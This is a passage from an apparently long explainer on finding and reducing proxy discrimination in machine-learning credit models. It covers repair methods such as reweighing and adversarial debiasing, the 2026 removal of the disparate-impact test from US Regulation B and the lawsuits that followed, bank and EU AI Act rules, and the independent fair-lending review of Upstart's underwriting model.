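Hurlin and colleagues found both outcomes in the German data. After they removed credit history, purpose or savings and retrained the tree, the gap in approvals was still significant. Removing account status narrowed the gap enough to pass the test, but lowered the AUC from 0.839 to 0.673. Removing loan duration lowered the AUC to 0.802.

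They had more success leaving the tree unchanged and fixing one feature at the same value for everyone. When they recorded every applicant as having no telephone, the p-value rose to 0.52 and the AUC fell only to 0.833. On a Taiwanese dataset, fixing the amount of a previous payment lowered the AUC of a boosted model from 0.770 to 0.767.

The German results are probably too optimistic, because Hurlin and colleagues trained, repaired and tested the tree on the same 1,000 loans. For the Taiwanese data, they tested on 8,575 cardholders who were not in the training sample, but they also used those cardholders in choosing the fixed value. Either repair could look worse on new applicants.

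The AUC also doesn't measure what a repair costs the lender. Across 12 possible repairs of the German tree, the average cost of wrong decisions rose by 11.5% to 14.5%, depending on how expensive a default was compared with a lost customer. One repair, which fixed the loan's purpose, lowered the cost by 8.7% when a default cost twice as much as a lost customer.

### Estimating with the characteristic and then averaging it out

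Dropping a feature also discards whatever it says about risk within groups. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that removes the proxy effect while keeping more accuracy than an outright ban. For a linear model, it works as follows:

1. Fit the regression from the coefficient-shift test that includes the protected characteristic, D = a + bW + cA.
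2. Score every applicant as a + bW + cĀ, where Ā is the average of A across all borrowers.

The second step uses the same Ā for everyone, so an applicant's own race has no effect on the score. The partial proxy from the previous section keeps its coefficient of 0.20, which dropping the feature would remove entirely. In the invented town, postcode's coefficient is zero, and everyone has a predicted default rate of 6%.

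For a model that isn't linear, the lender can calculate each applicant's prediction once for every racial group and average the results. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (Lam, 2024) proposes a similar method that scores everyone as if they belonged to one group, such as white applicants. The choice only moves all scores up or down together in a linear model, but it matters more in a flexible one, because the lender then applies the patterns found in that group to everyone.

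Both methods need people from different groups who share the same feature values. Lam gives the example of attendance at a historically Black college. Very few white borrowers attended one, so the data cannot separate the effect of the college from the effect of race. Lam suggests removing or replacing that value while keeping the rest of the education feature. The renting and store-card flags are an extreme case because no combination of the two occurs in both groups.

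Many lenders that use boosted trees train each tree on a random selection of features to reduce overfitting. A tree that doesn't receive race may split on postcode instead, so some of the proxy effect can remain even though race was in the training data. A lender using this method should check that the model relies on race wherever race predicts default better than its proxies do.

The method also does not narrow gaps that come from sound features. The Federal Reserve's similar adjustment, for example, left the racial gap in credit scores almost unchanged. A lender that wants to narrow such a gap has to take the gap itself into account when changing the model.

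### Reweighing and adversarial training

Reweighing changes how much each past loan counts in training, so that default is no longer related to group membership. Each loan's weight is the expected share of loans with the same group and outcome if group and default were unrelated, divided by the actual share. In the invented town, half of borrowers belong to group B and 6% of all borrowers default, so group B defaulters would be expected to make up 3% of all borrowers. They actually make up 4%, so their loans get a weight of 0.75.

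| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.98 | 1.50 |
| Group B | 1.02 | 0.75 |

With these weights, both groups have a default rate of 6%, and so do both sides of town. A model trained on the weighted loans therefore learns nothing from postcode. Reweighing has much less effect on a sound feature. In the town's other portfolio, it changes the predicted default rate from 12% to 11.8% for high utilisation and from 3% to 3.1% for low utilisation. The gap between the groups' average predictions narrows only from 1.8 percentage points to 1.7.

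Adversarial training builds a version of the reconstruction test into the training process. One common form trains a second model, the adversary, to guess the protected characteristic from the credit model's predictions. Training also adjusts the credit model to predict default well while making those guesses less accurate. Joint optimisation is more direct because it minimises prediction error and a measure of disparity together, with a weight on disparity that the developer chooses.

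These methods can reduce gaps that come from sound features, but only by sacrificing some accuracy. A model whose only feature is utilisation must ignore it to equalise the two groups' average predictions. A model with more features can instead rely more on those that predict default and differ less between groups.

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, measured the costs on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. None of the models used sensitive characteristics. The ratio in this table is a disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by that of other applicants, so 1 means equal rates:

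| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model with adversarial training | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The neural network was more accurate than the regression but had a wider gap. The adversarially trained model had a higher AUC than the regression and a much smaller gap than either of the others. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. A lender moving from a simple scorecard to a more complex model could therefore give up some of the extra accuracy to reduce disparities and still do better on both measures. These results come from one lender, and the loss of accuracy could differ with another set of features.

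### Searching for a fairer model of similar accuracy

Lenders can often find several models that are almost equally accurate but treat groups differently. Hurlin and colleagues varied the settings of their decision tree in 891 ways. Their original tree, with an AUC of 0.887, passed the test for equal approval rates, but 33 of the variants with AUCs between 0.83 and 0.92 failed it. A developer who looks only at the AUC could choose any of these trees.

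In US legal usage, a less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the lender's purpose with a smaller disparity. To search for one, a lender trains many models with different features, settings and penalties for disparity, and calculates each model's AUC and approval ratio. It can discard any model that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. Suppose the current model has an AUC of 0.752 and an approval ratio of 0.70, and the search finds one with an AUC of 0.751 and an approval ratio of 0.78. The lender then has to decide whether avoiding a loss of 0.001 in AUC justifies keeping the larger disparity.

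FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) compared such searches with the traditional approach, in which a compliance team identifies the features that contribute most to a disparity and drops or adjusts them. FinRegLab worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford and built credit card models ranging from a logistic regression with just over 40 features to a neural network with several hundred. JPMorgan Chase helped fund the study.

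Dropping or adjusting a few features made the models less accurate and did little or nothing for fairness. Automated methods, including joint optimisation and adversarial training, produced a range of models with larger gains in fairness and smaller losses of accuracy. FinRegLab attributes this to the automated methods taking more features into account. This fits the example of the ten overlapping features, where the other nine still carry the same information after one is removed.

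In a separate summary, FinRegLab reports that the results held for different populations and types of model. No automated method was always best, and the ranking depended on the model and the measure of fairness. Large gains in fairness could still come with some loss of accuracy. FinRegLab also ranks reweighing among the weaker methods, although it did well in Alcarva's study. The two studies may have tested different methods, because FinRegLab's main overview uses a similar word for changing the weight of a feature, while Alcarva's method changes the weight of each loan.

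### Why the new model needs testing again

Retraining a model to repair it produces a new model, and tests of the old one are weak evidence about how the new one behaves. As the German tree showed, the new model can use other features in place of the one the lender removed. The lender should therefore repeat both the search for joint proxies and the comparison of approval rates.

Changing a model to help one group can also harm another. The Federal Reserve's age-neutral weights, for example, lowered the scores of recent immigrants. A lender that has narrowed the gap between women and men should check again for gaps by race and age, and for combined groups such as older women.

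Choosing the best of many models exaggerates the improvement too. Suppose a lender compares 100 models that all have a true approval ratio of 0.80, and each measured ratio has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best model will appear to have a ratio of about 0.85. The exaggeration will be smaller in practice, because the models are tested on the same applicants and their errors are correlated. To get an unbiased estimate, the lender has to test the chosen model on applicants whose data weren't used to choose it.

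Finally, a repair can change the total number of approvals. Fixing a feature at a favourable value raises everyone's score, so more applicants pass the old cut-off. The approval ratio may then improve only because the lender has become less strict. Comparing the old and new models at the same overall approval rate removes this effect.

### Gillis's argument against judging a model by its inputs

The legal scholar Talia Gillis argued in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that regulators miss important forms of discrimination if they examine only an algorithm's inputs and not its outputs. Caro, Gillis and Nelson apply this argument to lending in *Modernizing Fair Lending* (2024). Older models used a few inputs, so a regulator could ask whether each one was a proxy or had a real connection with repayment. The three argue that modern models are too complex for this.

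A regulator could approve both the renting and store-card flags, for example, and still get a model that uses race perfectly. In the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, the forest's inputs were all permitted and inferring race explained little of its extra accuracy, yet its benefits were unequal. A regulator who removed every proxy would still have missed much of that inequality.

Robert Bartlett and colleagues take the opposite view and propose an "input accountability test". As Hurlin and colleagues describe it, the test checks each feature separately for correlation with the protected characteristic and excludes any that fail. This gives lenders a clear rule, but it can miss a proxy made of several features.

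Judging a model by its results requires a choice of which results to compare. Caro and colleagues say that enforcement has focused on whether groups get equal outcomes, such as approval rates and prices, and has neglected whether the model predicts repayment equally well for each group. Equal outcomes and equal accuracy can conflict. A lender that approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants could equalise the rates by approving two fifths of the rejected Black applicants at random. The new borrowers would be no more likely to repay than those it still rejects, and defaulting would harm some of them. Better data on Black applicants would help the lender find those who will repay, but it could also widen the gap in approvals. Caro and colleagues propose that regulators weigh both aims, and use a simulated lender to show how.

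Their approach deals with harms that a check of inputs would miss, but results alone are not enough to identify a proxy. In the invented town, a model that uses only postcode gives group B an average predicted default rate 1.4 percentage points higher than group A's. In the other portfolio, the gap is 1.8 points for a model that uses only utilisation. A regulator who looked only at the size of the gap would object more strongly to utilisation, which is a sound feature, than to postcode, which is a pure proxy.

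## What lending law and bank supervisors ask for

Until July 2026, US regulators could judge a credit-scoring model partly by its results, roughly as Gillis and her co-authors recommend. A lender could break federal credit law by causing unjustified harm to a protected group, even if it intended none. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under that law, has now removed liability for unintended harm from its rules. Neither the old rules nor the new ones require specific statistical tests, and most of the tests described so far are voluntary.

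| Test | Legal position for lenders |
|---|---|
| Noise features, shadows and knockoffs | Voluntary |
| Planted shortcuts | Voluntary |
| Importance scores | Voluntary, though US lenders need some way to identify their reasons for rejecting people |
| Paired tests | Voluntary, with some legal protection for the results in the US |
| Coefficient-shift test | Voluntary, though Colorado's draft would require it of life insurers |
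| Out-of-time samples | Suggested in non-binding US bank guidance |
| Search for a less discriminatory model | Voluntary, but useful against claims under US housing law and some state laws |

### The change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, age and other characteristics in 1976. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, included an "effects test", or disparate-impact liability. Under this test, a neutral practice that harmed a protected group more than others could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with a less harmful practice. This gave lenders a legal reason to compare approval rates between groups and look for fairer models.

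The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 and in force since July 21, removes the effects test and states that the Act does not include one. The new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics", but only if they are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those characteristics.

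This covers far fewer cases than the statistical meaning of a proxy. In the invented town, postcode is a pure proxy for race whatever the lender intended. A lender that chose postcode to keep out group B would break the law, but one whose boosted trees picked it from hundreds of features probably would not, at least under this Act. The coefficient-shift test can show that postcode predicts default only through race, but not why the lender uses postcode.

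If a lender runs the test, learns that postcode is a proxy and keeps it anyway, a rejected applicant could argue that this shows intent to discriminate. The CFPB declined to say what evidence would be enough to prove intent and left the question to the courts. It also declined to confirm that lenders may continue estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

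Lenders may therefore worry that testing will produce evidence against them. Regulation B offers some protection through a privilege that keeps the results of self-tests from regulators and people who sue, provided the lender corrects any likely violations it finds. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending mock applicants to a branch, so it does not cover a coefficient-shift test, which is a statistical analysis of existing loan files.

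### The arguments for and against the change

The legal dispute is about what Congress meant by discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other protected characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to an action's effects, with phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable". The CFPB argues that the credit law has no such phrase and so prohibits only intentional discrimination.

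Opponents reply that the Court has also allowed these claims where the phrase is missing. In 2015 it applied disparate impact to two sections of the Fair Housing Act, and the one on home loans does not refer to effects. The CFPB answers that this section has other evidence of its scope, because it exempts property appraisers, and the exemption would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The exceptions in the credit law, by contrast, let lenders openly consider things like age or marital status, which would otherwise be intentional discrimination.

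The legislative history supports the opponents. A Senate report from 1976 said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it cited the employment case that established disparate impact. The CFPB accepts that this is evidence of what Congress intended but gives more weight to the text. Opponents also point out that the Act makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB responds that the provision could refer to different degrees of intent.

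Earlier court decisions do not settle whether the Act covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the two decisions that found coverage, on other grounds.

The two sides also disagree about the practical effects. The CFPB fears that the threat of liability pushes lenders to consider race when setting policies and discourages new methods that could expand credit. Opponents said that it gave no examples of this, and that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that deliberate proxies remain illegal, but this does not help an applicant harmed by a proxy that no one intended the model to use. FinRegLab found that automated searches produced fairer models with small losses of accuracy, which suggests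 that the old duty need not have burdened lenders much. The finding does not address the objection that lenders should not consider race at all when choosing a model.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

### The lawsuits

Two fair-housing and fair-lending groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued the CFPB in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026, along with two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes BLDS as providing statistical analysis to banks and government bodies and SolasAI as a software developer. Both companies have a commercial interest in the case, because the effects test gave lenders a reason to buy fair-lending analysis.

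The four plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the Act and 50 years of consistent regulation, and that the CFPB relied on assertions instead of evidence. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also claim that the Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, held office unlawfully. If the judge agreed with that claim, she could strike down the rule without deciding whether the Act covers disparate impact.

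The rule applies while the case continues because the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), both sides are asking Judge Beryl Howell to decide the case without a trial, and the last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027. The article predicts that the loser will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community-development groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The US Chamber of Commerce asked a federal appeals court to hold that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The court ruled for the defendants on such a claim in August, but the Chamber's summary, *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), does not mention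 a ruling on whether the Act allows these claims at all.

### What remains under housing and state law

Disparate-impact claims over home loans remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision interprets the statute itself. The Act covers race and sex but not age or marital status, so a mortgage lender whose model unintentionally disadvantages Black applicants could still face a federal claim, but one whose model unintentionally disadvantages older applicants would be harder to challenge. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, people can no longer use Regulation B to support a disparate-impact claim.

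Some states have their own rules. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college as a feature. The Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

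One commenter on the CFPB's rule expected these other laws to keep banks' fair-lending programmes largely unchanged. That seems likely for a national bank with a mortgage business. A company that offers only credit cards, in states without such laws, has less reason to keep testing.

### Reasons for rejecting an applicant

Regulation B also requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and the 2026 rule did not change this. A lender must name the features that counted most, even if their link with repayment is unclear, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. It doesn't have to explain how or why those features counted.

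The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied this duty to complex algorithms, telling lenders that they could not use a model too complex for them to give accurate reasons. It also warned that many explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check how accurate those methods are.

The CFPB withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed it as withdrawn in April 2026. The withdrawal removed the Bureau's guidance on algorithms, but the duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column by the head of a risk-management company, reports that the Bureau issued a similar circular in May 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

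The official commentary on Regulation B accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each feature with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The choice can change the answer, as this invented example shows:

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
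| Utilisation | 15 | 50 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 50 | 45 |

Compared with all applicants, this person lost 35 points on utilisation and 30 on credit history, so utilisation is the main reason. Compared with applicants who just passed, the person lost 10 points on utilisation and 25 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. SHAP values measured from the average prediction for all applicants resemble the first comparison. In the example from the first section, they would rank utilisation as the woman's main reason and postcode as the second.

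Accurate reasons can also expose an error in the data. If a branch recorded an income of $30,000 as 30, an applicant told that her income was too low might realise that the lender had the wrong figure. She would be much less likely to spot a proxy, because she would see postcode listed on the notice with no sign that it stood in for race.

### Guidance for banks on model risk

US bank supervisors treat models mainly as a source of financial risk. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the main guidance since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

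The new guidance is not binding, and the supervisors say they will not criticise a bank for not following it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the timing can now vary with the model and its use.

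Several of its recommendations relate to the faults described earlier. Developers may test a model on an out-of-time sample, which can reveal a shortcut that has stopped working. A bank should usually validate a model before first using it, and the people who challenge the model should be independent enough to be objective. A bank that buys a model whose code the vendor keeps secret should still try to understand the design and check the results. It could use permutation importance or paired tests, since neither needs the code.

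The supervisors mention interpretability measures as one possible way to check whether a model's design is sound when assessing the theory behind it is impractical. They don't say which measures to use or how to tell whether a measure works. A validator could therefore follow the guidance by presenting a chart of SHAP values without knowing how often such a chart reveals a planted shortcut.

The guidance also defines model risk as the "potential for adverse financial consequences". A proxy that predicts default accurately might cause the bank no loss unless someone sues, so a bank could follow the guidance closely and still overlook the proxy.

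A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls for them. The exclusion therefore applies to the language models in the paired tests described earlier, but not to a conventional boosted-tree model.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. A July 2026 amendment postponed the start of the duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

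Under the EU AI Act, a lender that builds its own model will have to manage the model's risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and arrange for people to oversee it. It must also test the model's accuracy and robustness, and examine the training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Under strict conditions, developers may use sensitive data such as race to look for these biases, which could make the coefficient-shift test possible for lenders that would otherwise lack the data. The Act does not require that test or any other particular test for proxies. Lenders can assess their own compliance without an outside body. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

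Before using a credit-scoring system, a lender must also assess its effects on fundamental rights, including which groups it could harm. EU equality law already prohibits indirect discrimination by race and sex in services, which is similar to disparate impact. European lenders must therefore justify practices that put people of a particular race or sex at a disadvantage, even if the harm is unintentional.

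Banks can prepare largely by extending their existing controls, because the Act treats banks that follow the governance rules in financial law as meeting most of its quality management requirements. The European Banking Authority compared the Act with banking law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions. Less is publicly known about how far individual lenders have got with the new work, such as examining old training data for bias.

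The Act covers a model that was in use before the deadline only if the lender significantly changes its design afterwards, which may give some lenders a reason to keep an old model. It is unclear whether a simple logistic-regression scorecard counts as AI under the Act, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines place some uses of logistic regression outside the definition.

### New York's guidance for insurers

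New York's Department of Financial Services has gone further than most lending regulators in describing how to look for proxies, although its guidance covers insurers. Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, explains how existing discrimination law applies to AI and outside consumer data. Under the letter, an insurer should check whether its use of these has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it should look for a legitimate explanation, and then for a less discriminatory alternative that meets the same need.

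The department suggests comparing approval rates between groups and using SHAP-style values or regression coefficients to find which features contribute to a gap. Like the regressions in Colorado's draft, these methods need data on actual claims to establish that a feature is a proxy.

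## What a reviewer can find out about a lender's model

Outsiders rarely get to test a lender's working model, and when they do, the results are usually confidential. Upstart is the best-documented exception. After the college-swap test, it agreed with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to an outside review, on terms set out in the Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020). The law firm Relman Colfax acted as monitor, with help from the machine-learning company Sentrana and the statistician Bernard Siskin of BLDS, and published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

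### The terms of the Upstart review

Upstart paid for the review, up to $1.75 million, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The company had to supply the data needed for the tests, but it could withhold its source code, and any details of its algorithms beyond what the monitor judged necessary.

Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations. In return, the two groups promised not to sue it under federal credit or housing law while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could sue over its lending, but they could not ask a court to enforce the agreement.

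The agreement also kept Upstart's specific test results out of the public reports. Readers can see scores from some of the proxy tests, but they learn only that the gap in approvals exceeded a limit.

The monitor did some of its testing on a copy of the model, then checked promising alternatives inside Upstart's systems. When it tested for racial proxies, the features had generic titles instead of their real names. Hiding the names helps keep reviewers from relying on hunches about a feature, but makes it harder to notice one that duplicates an address or records something that happened after the loan. Relman Colfax later wrote that the confidentiality safeguards made testing much slower than a company's internal tests.

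The review did not settle the argument over the college-swap test. Upstart had stopped using colleges' average test scores before the testing began, and the monitor did not measure how that change affected the results.

### The monitor's search for proxies

Relman Colfax defined a close proxy as a feature whose predictive value comes "solely or largely" from its correlation with a protected characteristic. It first looked for features that predict the characteristic. If it found any, it would retrain Upstart's model within each group, with and without those features, to see whether they still improved its predictions.

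The monitor began the search with a version of the reconstruction test, training models to predict borrowers' race and national origin, sex or age group from all of Upstart's features. It compared the models' F1 scores for each group with those of random guesses that matched the group's share of borrowers. Ages came from dates of birth, but sex was inferred from first names and race from surnames and addresses.

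| Characteristic | Random guessing | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Upstart's features revealed a lot about age and little about race. The result for sex is harder to interpret, because F1 scores depend on the size of the group. Random guessing gets an F1 score about equal to the group's share of borrowers, so its score of 0.649 suggests the group made up about 65% of them. Labelling every borrower as a member would then score 0.787, which is higher than either model's score. AUC would have been a better measure, since it doesn't depend on group size.

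The monitor then calculated an information value for each feature, to find out which ones predicted the characteristic best. For two groups, the usual formula is

information value = Σ (share of group A in the range − share of group B in the range) × ln(share of group A / share of group B),

where the sum covers all the feature's ranges. The monitor flagged any feature above 0.3. In the invented town, where postcode matches race for 80% of people, postcode has an information value of 1.66. A yes/no feature reaches 0.3 if it matches race for about 64% of people.

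None of Upstart's features scored above 0.1 for race or 0.3 for sex, so the monitor did no retraining for either. A pure proxy that matches race for only 60% of people would also score below 0.3 and not reach the second stage. Many such features could combine into a strong proxy, but the models trained on all the features together should reveal that, and they showed little sign of one for race. These results are fairly good evidence against strong proxies for race, although errors in the inferred labels may have lowered the scores.

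Relman Colfax cautions that it could not rule out proxies formed by combinations of features inside the model. The renting and store-card flags are an example of the problem, since each has an information value of zero on its own. A random forest trained on both could still find the pattern the two form together, so the low score for race is some evidence against joint proxies too.

### Features that predicted age

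Some features did exceed 0.3 for age, including the year of an applicant's most recent degree. Relman Colfax therefore trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on those aged 62 or over, each time with and without the flagged features. The features improved performance by a small but statistically significant amount in at least one group.

The monitor concluded that the features were not solely proxies for age. They could still have been largely proxies, which the monitor's definition also covers. The monitor removed the flagged features together, so one sound feature could have produced the effect while another was a pure proxy.

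Upstart also compared SHAP values for the less traditional features in a sample of 100,000 applicants, and reported nearly the same average contribution for older and younger people. This comparison works only if the values keep their plus and minus signs when averaged. In the invented town, a postcode-only model gives postcode an average SHAP value of −0.72 percentage points in group A and +0.72 in group B. The average absolute value is 1.2 points in both groups, so comparing absolute values would hide the difference.

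Upstart had already limited some of the features that measure time before all these tests. A lender can, for example, treat every account older than ten years as ten years old, so that the feature no longer separates people in their fifties from people in their seventies. The monitor recommended tighter limits for non-traditional features such as graduation year, and Upstart adopted them.

### Upstart's own proxy test

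Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* describes a more direct test. The company measures how well a feature predicts default or early repayment among all borrowers and within a demographic group, then compares the two to get a "normalized proxy score". A feature that loses most of its predictive power within groups gets a low score and may be a proxy. Upstart gives the example of first names, which might predict default only because some names are more common among older people.

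The within-group test covers every feature, including those the model doesn't use yet but might after an update, so it can catch weak proxies that would stay below the monitor's limit of 0.3. However, Upstart infers race from surnames and locations, and wrong race labels can make a proxy look sound, as they can in the coefficient-shift test.

Testing each feature outside the model can also miss a proxy. Suppose southern borrowers in each racial group have higher credit utilisation, so postcode predicts default within groups and passes the test. Once the model includes utilisation, postcode may add only information about race. The monitor's retraining test would handle this better, because it keeps the other features in the model. Neither test fully solves the problem of joint proxies.

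### Approval gaps and the argument over alternatives

The monitor also compared approval rates between groups without adjusting for credit scores or other features, because an adjustment can hide a gap that a different model would reduce. It searched for a fairer model if a group's approval ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant.

Only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90, both in early 2021 and in later checks. Gaps in interest rates stayed within the monitor's limits. The approval gap may have been wider at some of Upstart's other partner banks, because the monitor's first analysis used a large bank with the highest maximum interest rate. Upstart rejects applicants whose calculated rate is above a bank's maximum, so a bank with a lower maximum would reject some of the people who were offered expensive loans at the large bank.

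Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge" and pointed to inequities in credit scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The monitor then trained many alternatives with different features and settings. Two of them show what the company and its partners stood to gain or lose. The error points come from Upstart's own measure of accuracy, which covers both default and early repayment:

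| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lending partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would earn more in fees from either model, while its partners would bear the expected losses. But the profit estimates assume the existing model's predictions are correct, which puts any model that disagrees with it at a disadvantage. Model 2 was also about as good as the existing model at predicting default alone.

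Both models raised the approval ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The monitor favoured Model 2 because its error was no more than 10 points above the existing model's. The monitor had estimated from five held-back parts of the data that the existing model's error had a standard error of 10 points, and it treated any alternative within that margin as good enough.

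Upstart instead measured the difference between two models on the same data. The two methods can disagree. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts of the data are 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 points, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each part. The alternative passes the monitor's test because 5 points is less than the standard error of the existing model's average, which is 14 points. Upstart's test would show that the alternative is consistently worse.

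Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another, but it does not show whether the loss of accuracy matters in practice. The monitor tried to find out by experimenting on a simplified version of the model. On loans from the training years, a fairer alternative was 8.9 points worse than its baseline. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of the five parts. This is suggestive, but the monitor chose which features to remove using data that included the later loans, so the test was not fully out of time.

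The monitor's limit is also flawed because it depends on how much test data a lender has. With the 15 parts that Upstart used, the limit would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would have passed only narrowly. A lender with little data might have to accept a much larger loss of accuracy than one with a lot. Some lenders avoid this by setting a maximum loss beforehand, such as a 5% drop in a standard accuracy measure.

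Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor recommended its method for future updates instead of Model 2. Upstart adopted most of the recommendations but not this standard for accuracy, objecting that it would reduce its models' accuracy too much. It proposed its own approach, which the monitor did not verify. Upstart planned to use adversarial training to reduce gaps in approvals, but only when the ratio fell below 0.80.

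Relman Colfax warned that lenders will rarely adopt a fairer model if they require it to match the existing model's measured accuracy, because they have already optimised the existing model for that measure. For personal loans, lenders have had much less legal reason to resolve the dispute over this requirement since Regulation B lost its effects test.

### Learning from a short summary of a complex model

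Most reviewers have less access than the Upstart monitor and depend on explanation tools. FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford evaluated open-source tools and products from seven companies, including Fiddler AI, SolasAI and Zest AI, on credit models. They tested whether the features a tool identified drove the model's predictions, and whether different tools gave similar results. Some tools identified the important features reliably, but none was best at every task.

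*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies how much a regulator can achieve with only a five-feature summary of a lender's model. The data were about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. A hypothetical lender trained boosted trees on 518 features, and the regulator saw only a linear regression of the model's predictions on five of them. The regulator could specify the coefficients in that regression but left the rest of the model to the lender.

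They compared a general summary, which used the five features that best predict repayment, with a targeted summary, which used the five that best predict whether a borrower belongs to a racial or ethnic minority.

| Lender's model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
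| Only five features allowed | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| General summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |

With either summary, the complex model was more accurate than the five-feature model and had smaller gaps. The targeted summary nearly eliminated the approval gap. But it reduced the gap in predicted repayment by only 0.6 points more than the general summary did, so its advantage may depend on the approval cut-off, an 85% chance of repayment.

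The targeted summary does better because it covers the features over which the regulator and lender disagree. Suppose that a regulator is worried about a recession, and that having a home-equity credit line predicts repayment in good times but default in bad ones. A summary that shows only how the model uses past defaults would not help the regulator, even if past defaults explain most of the model's predictions.

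Blattner and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a regulator should prefer such a summary to a simple model if a few features describe the regulator's disagreement with the lender better than they describe the model the regulator would ideally want. A simple model can be better if the disagreement is large and complicated.

In the recession experiment, the targeted summary did only slightly better than the general one. The mean squared error in bad times was 0.178 with no restriction, 0.156 with a general summary and just under 0.156 with a targeted one. The experiment represented the recession with the extreme assumption that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all repay in good times and all default in bad ones.

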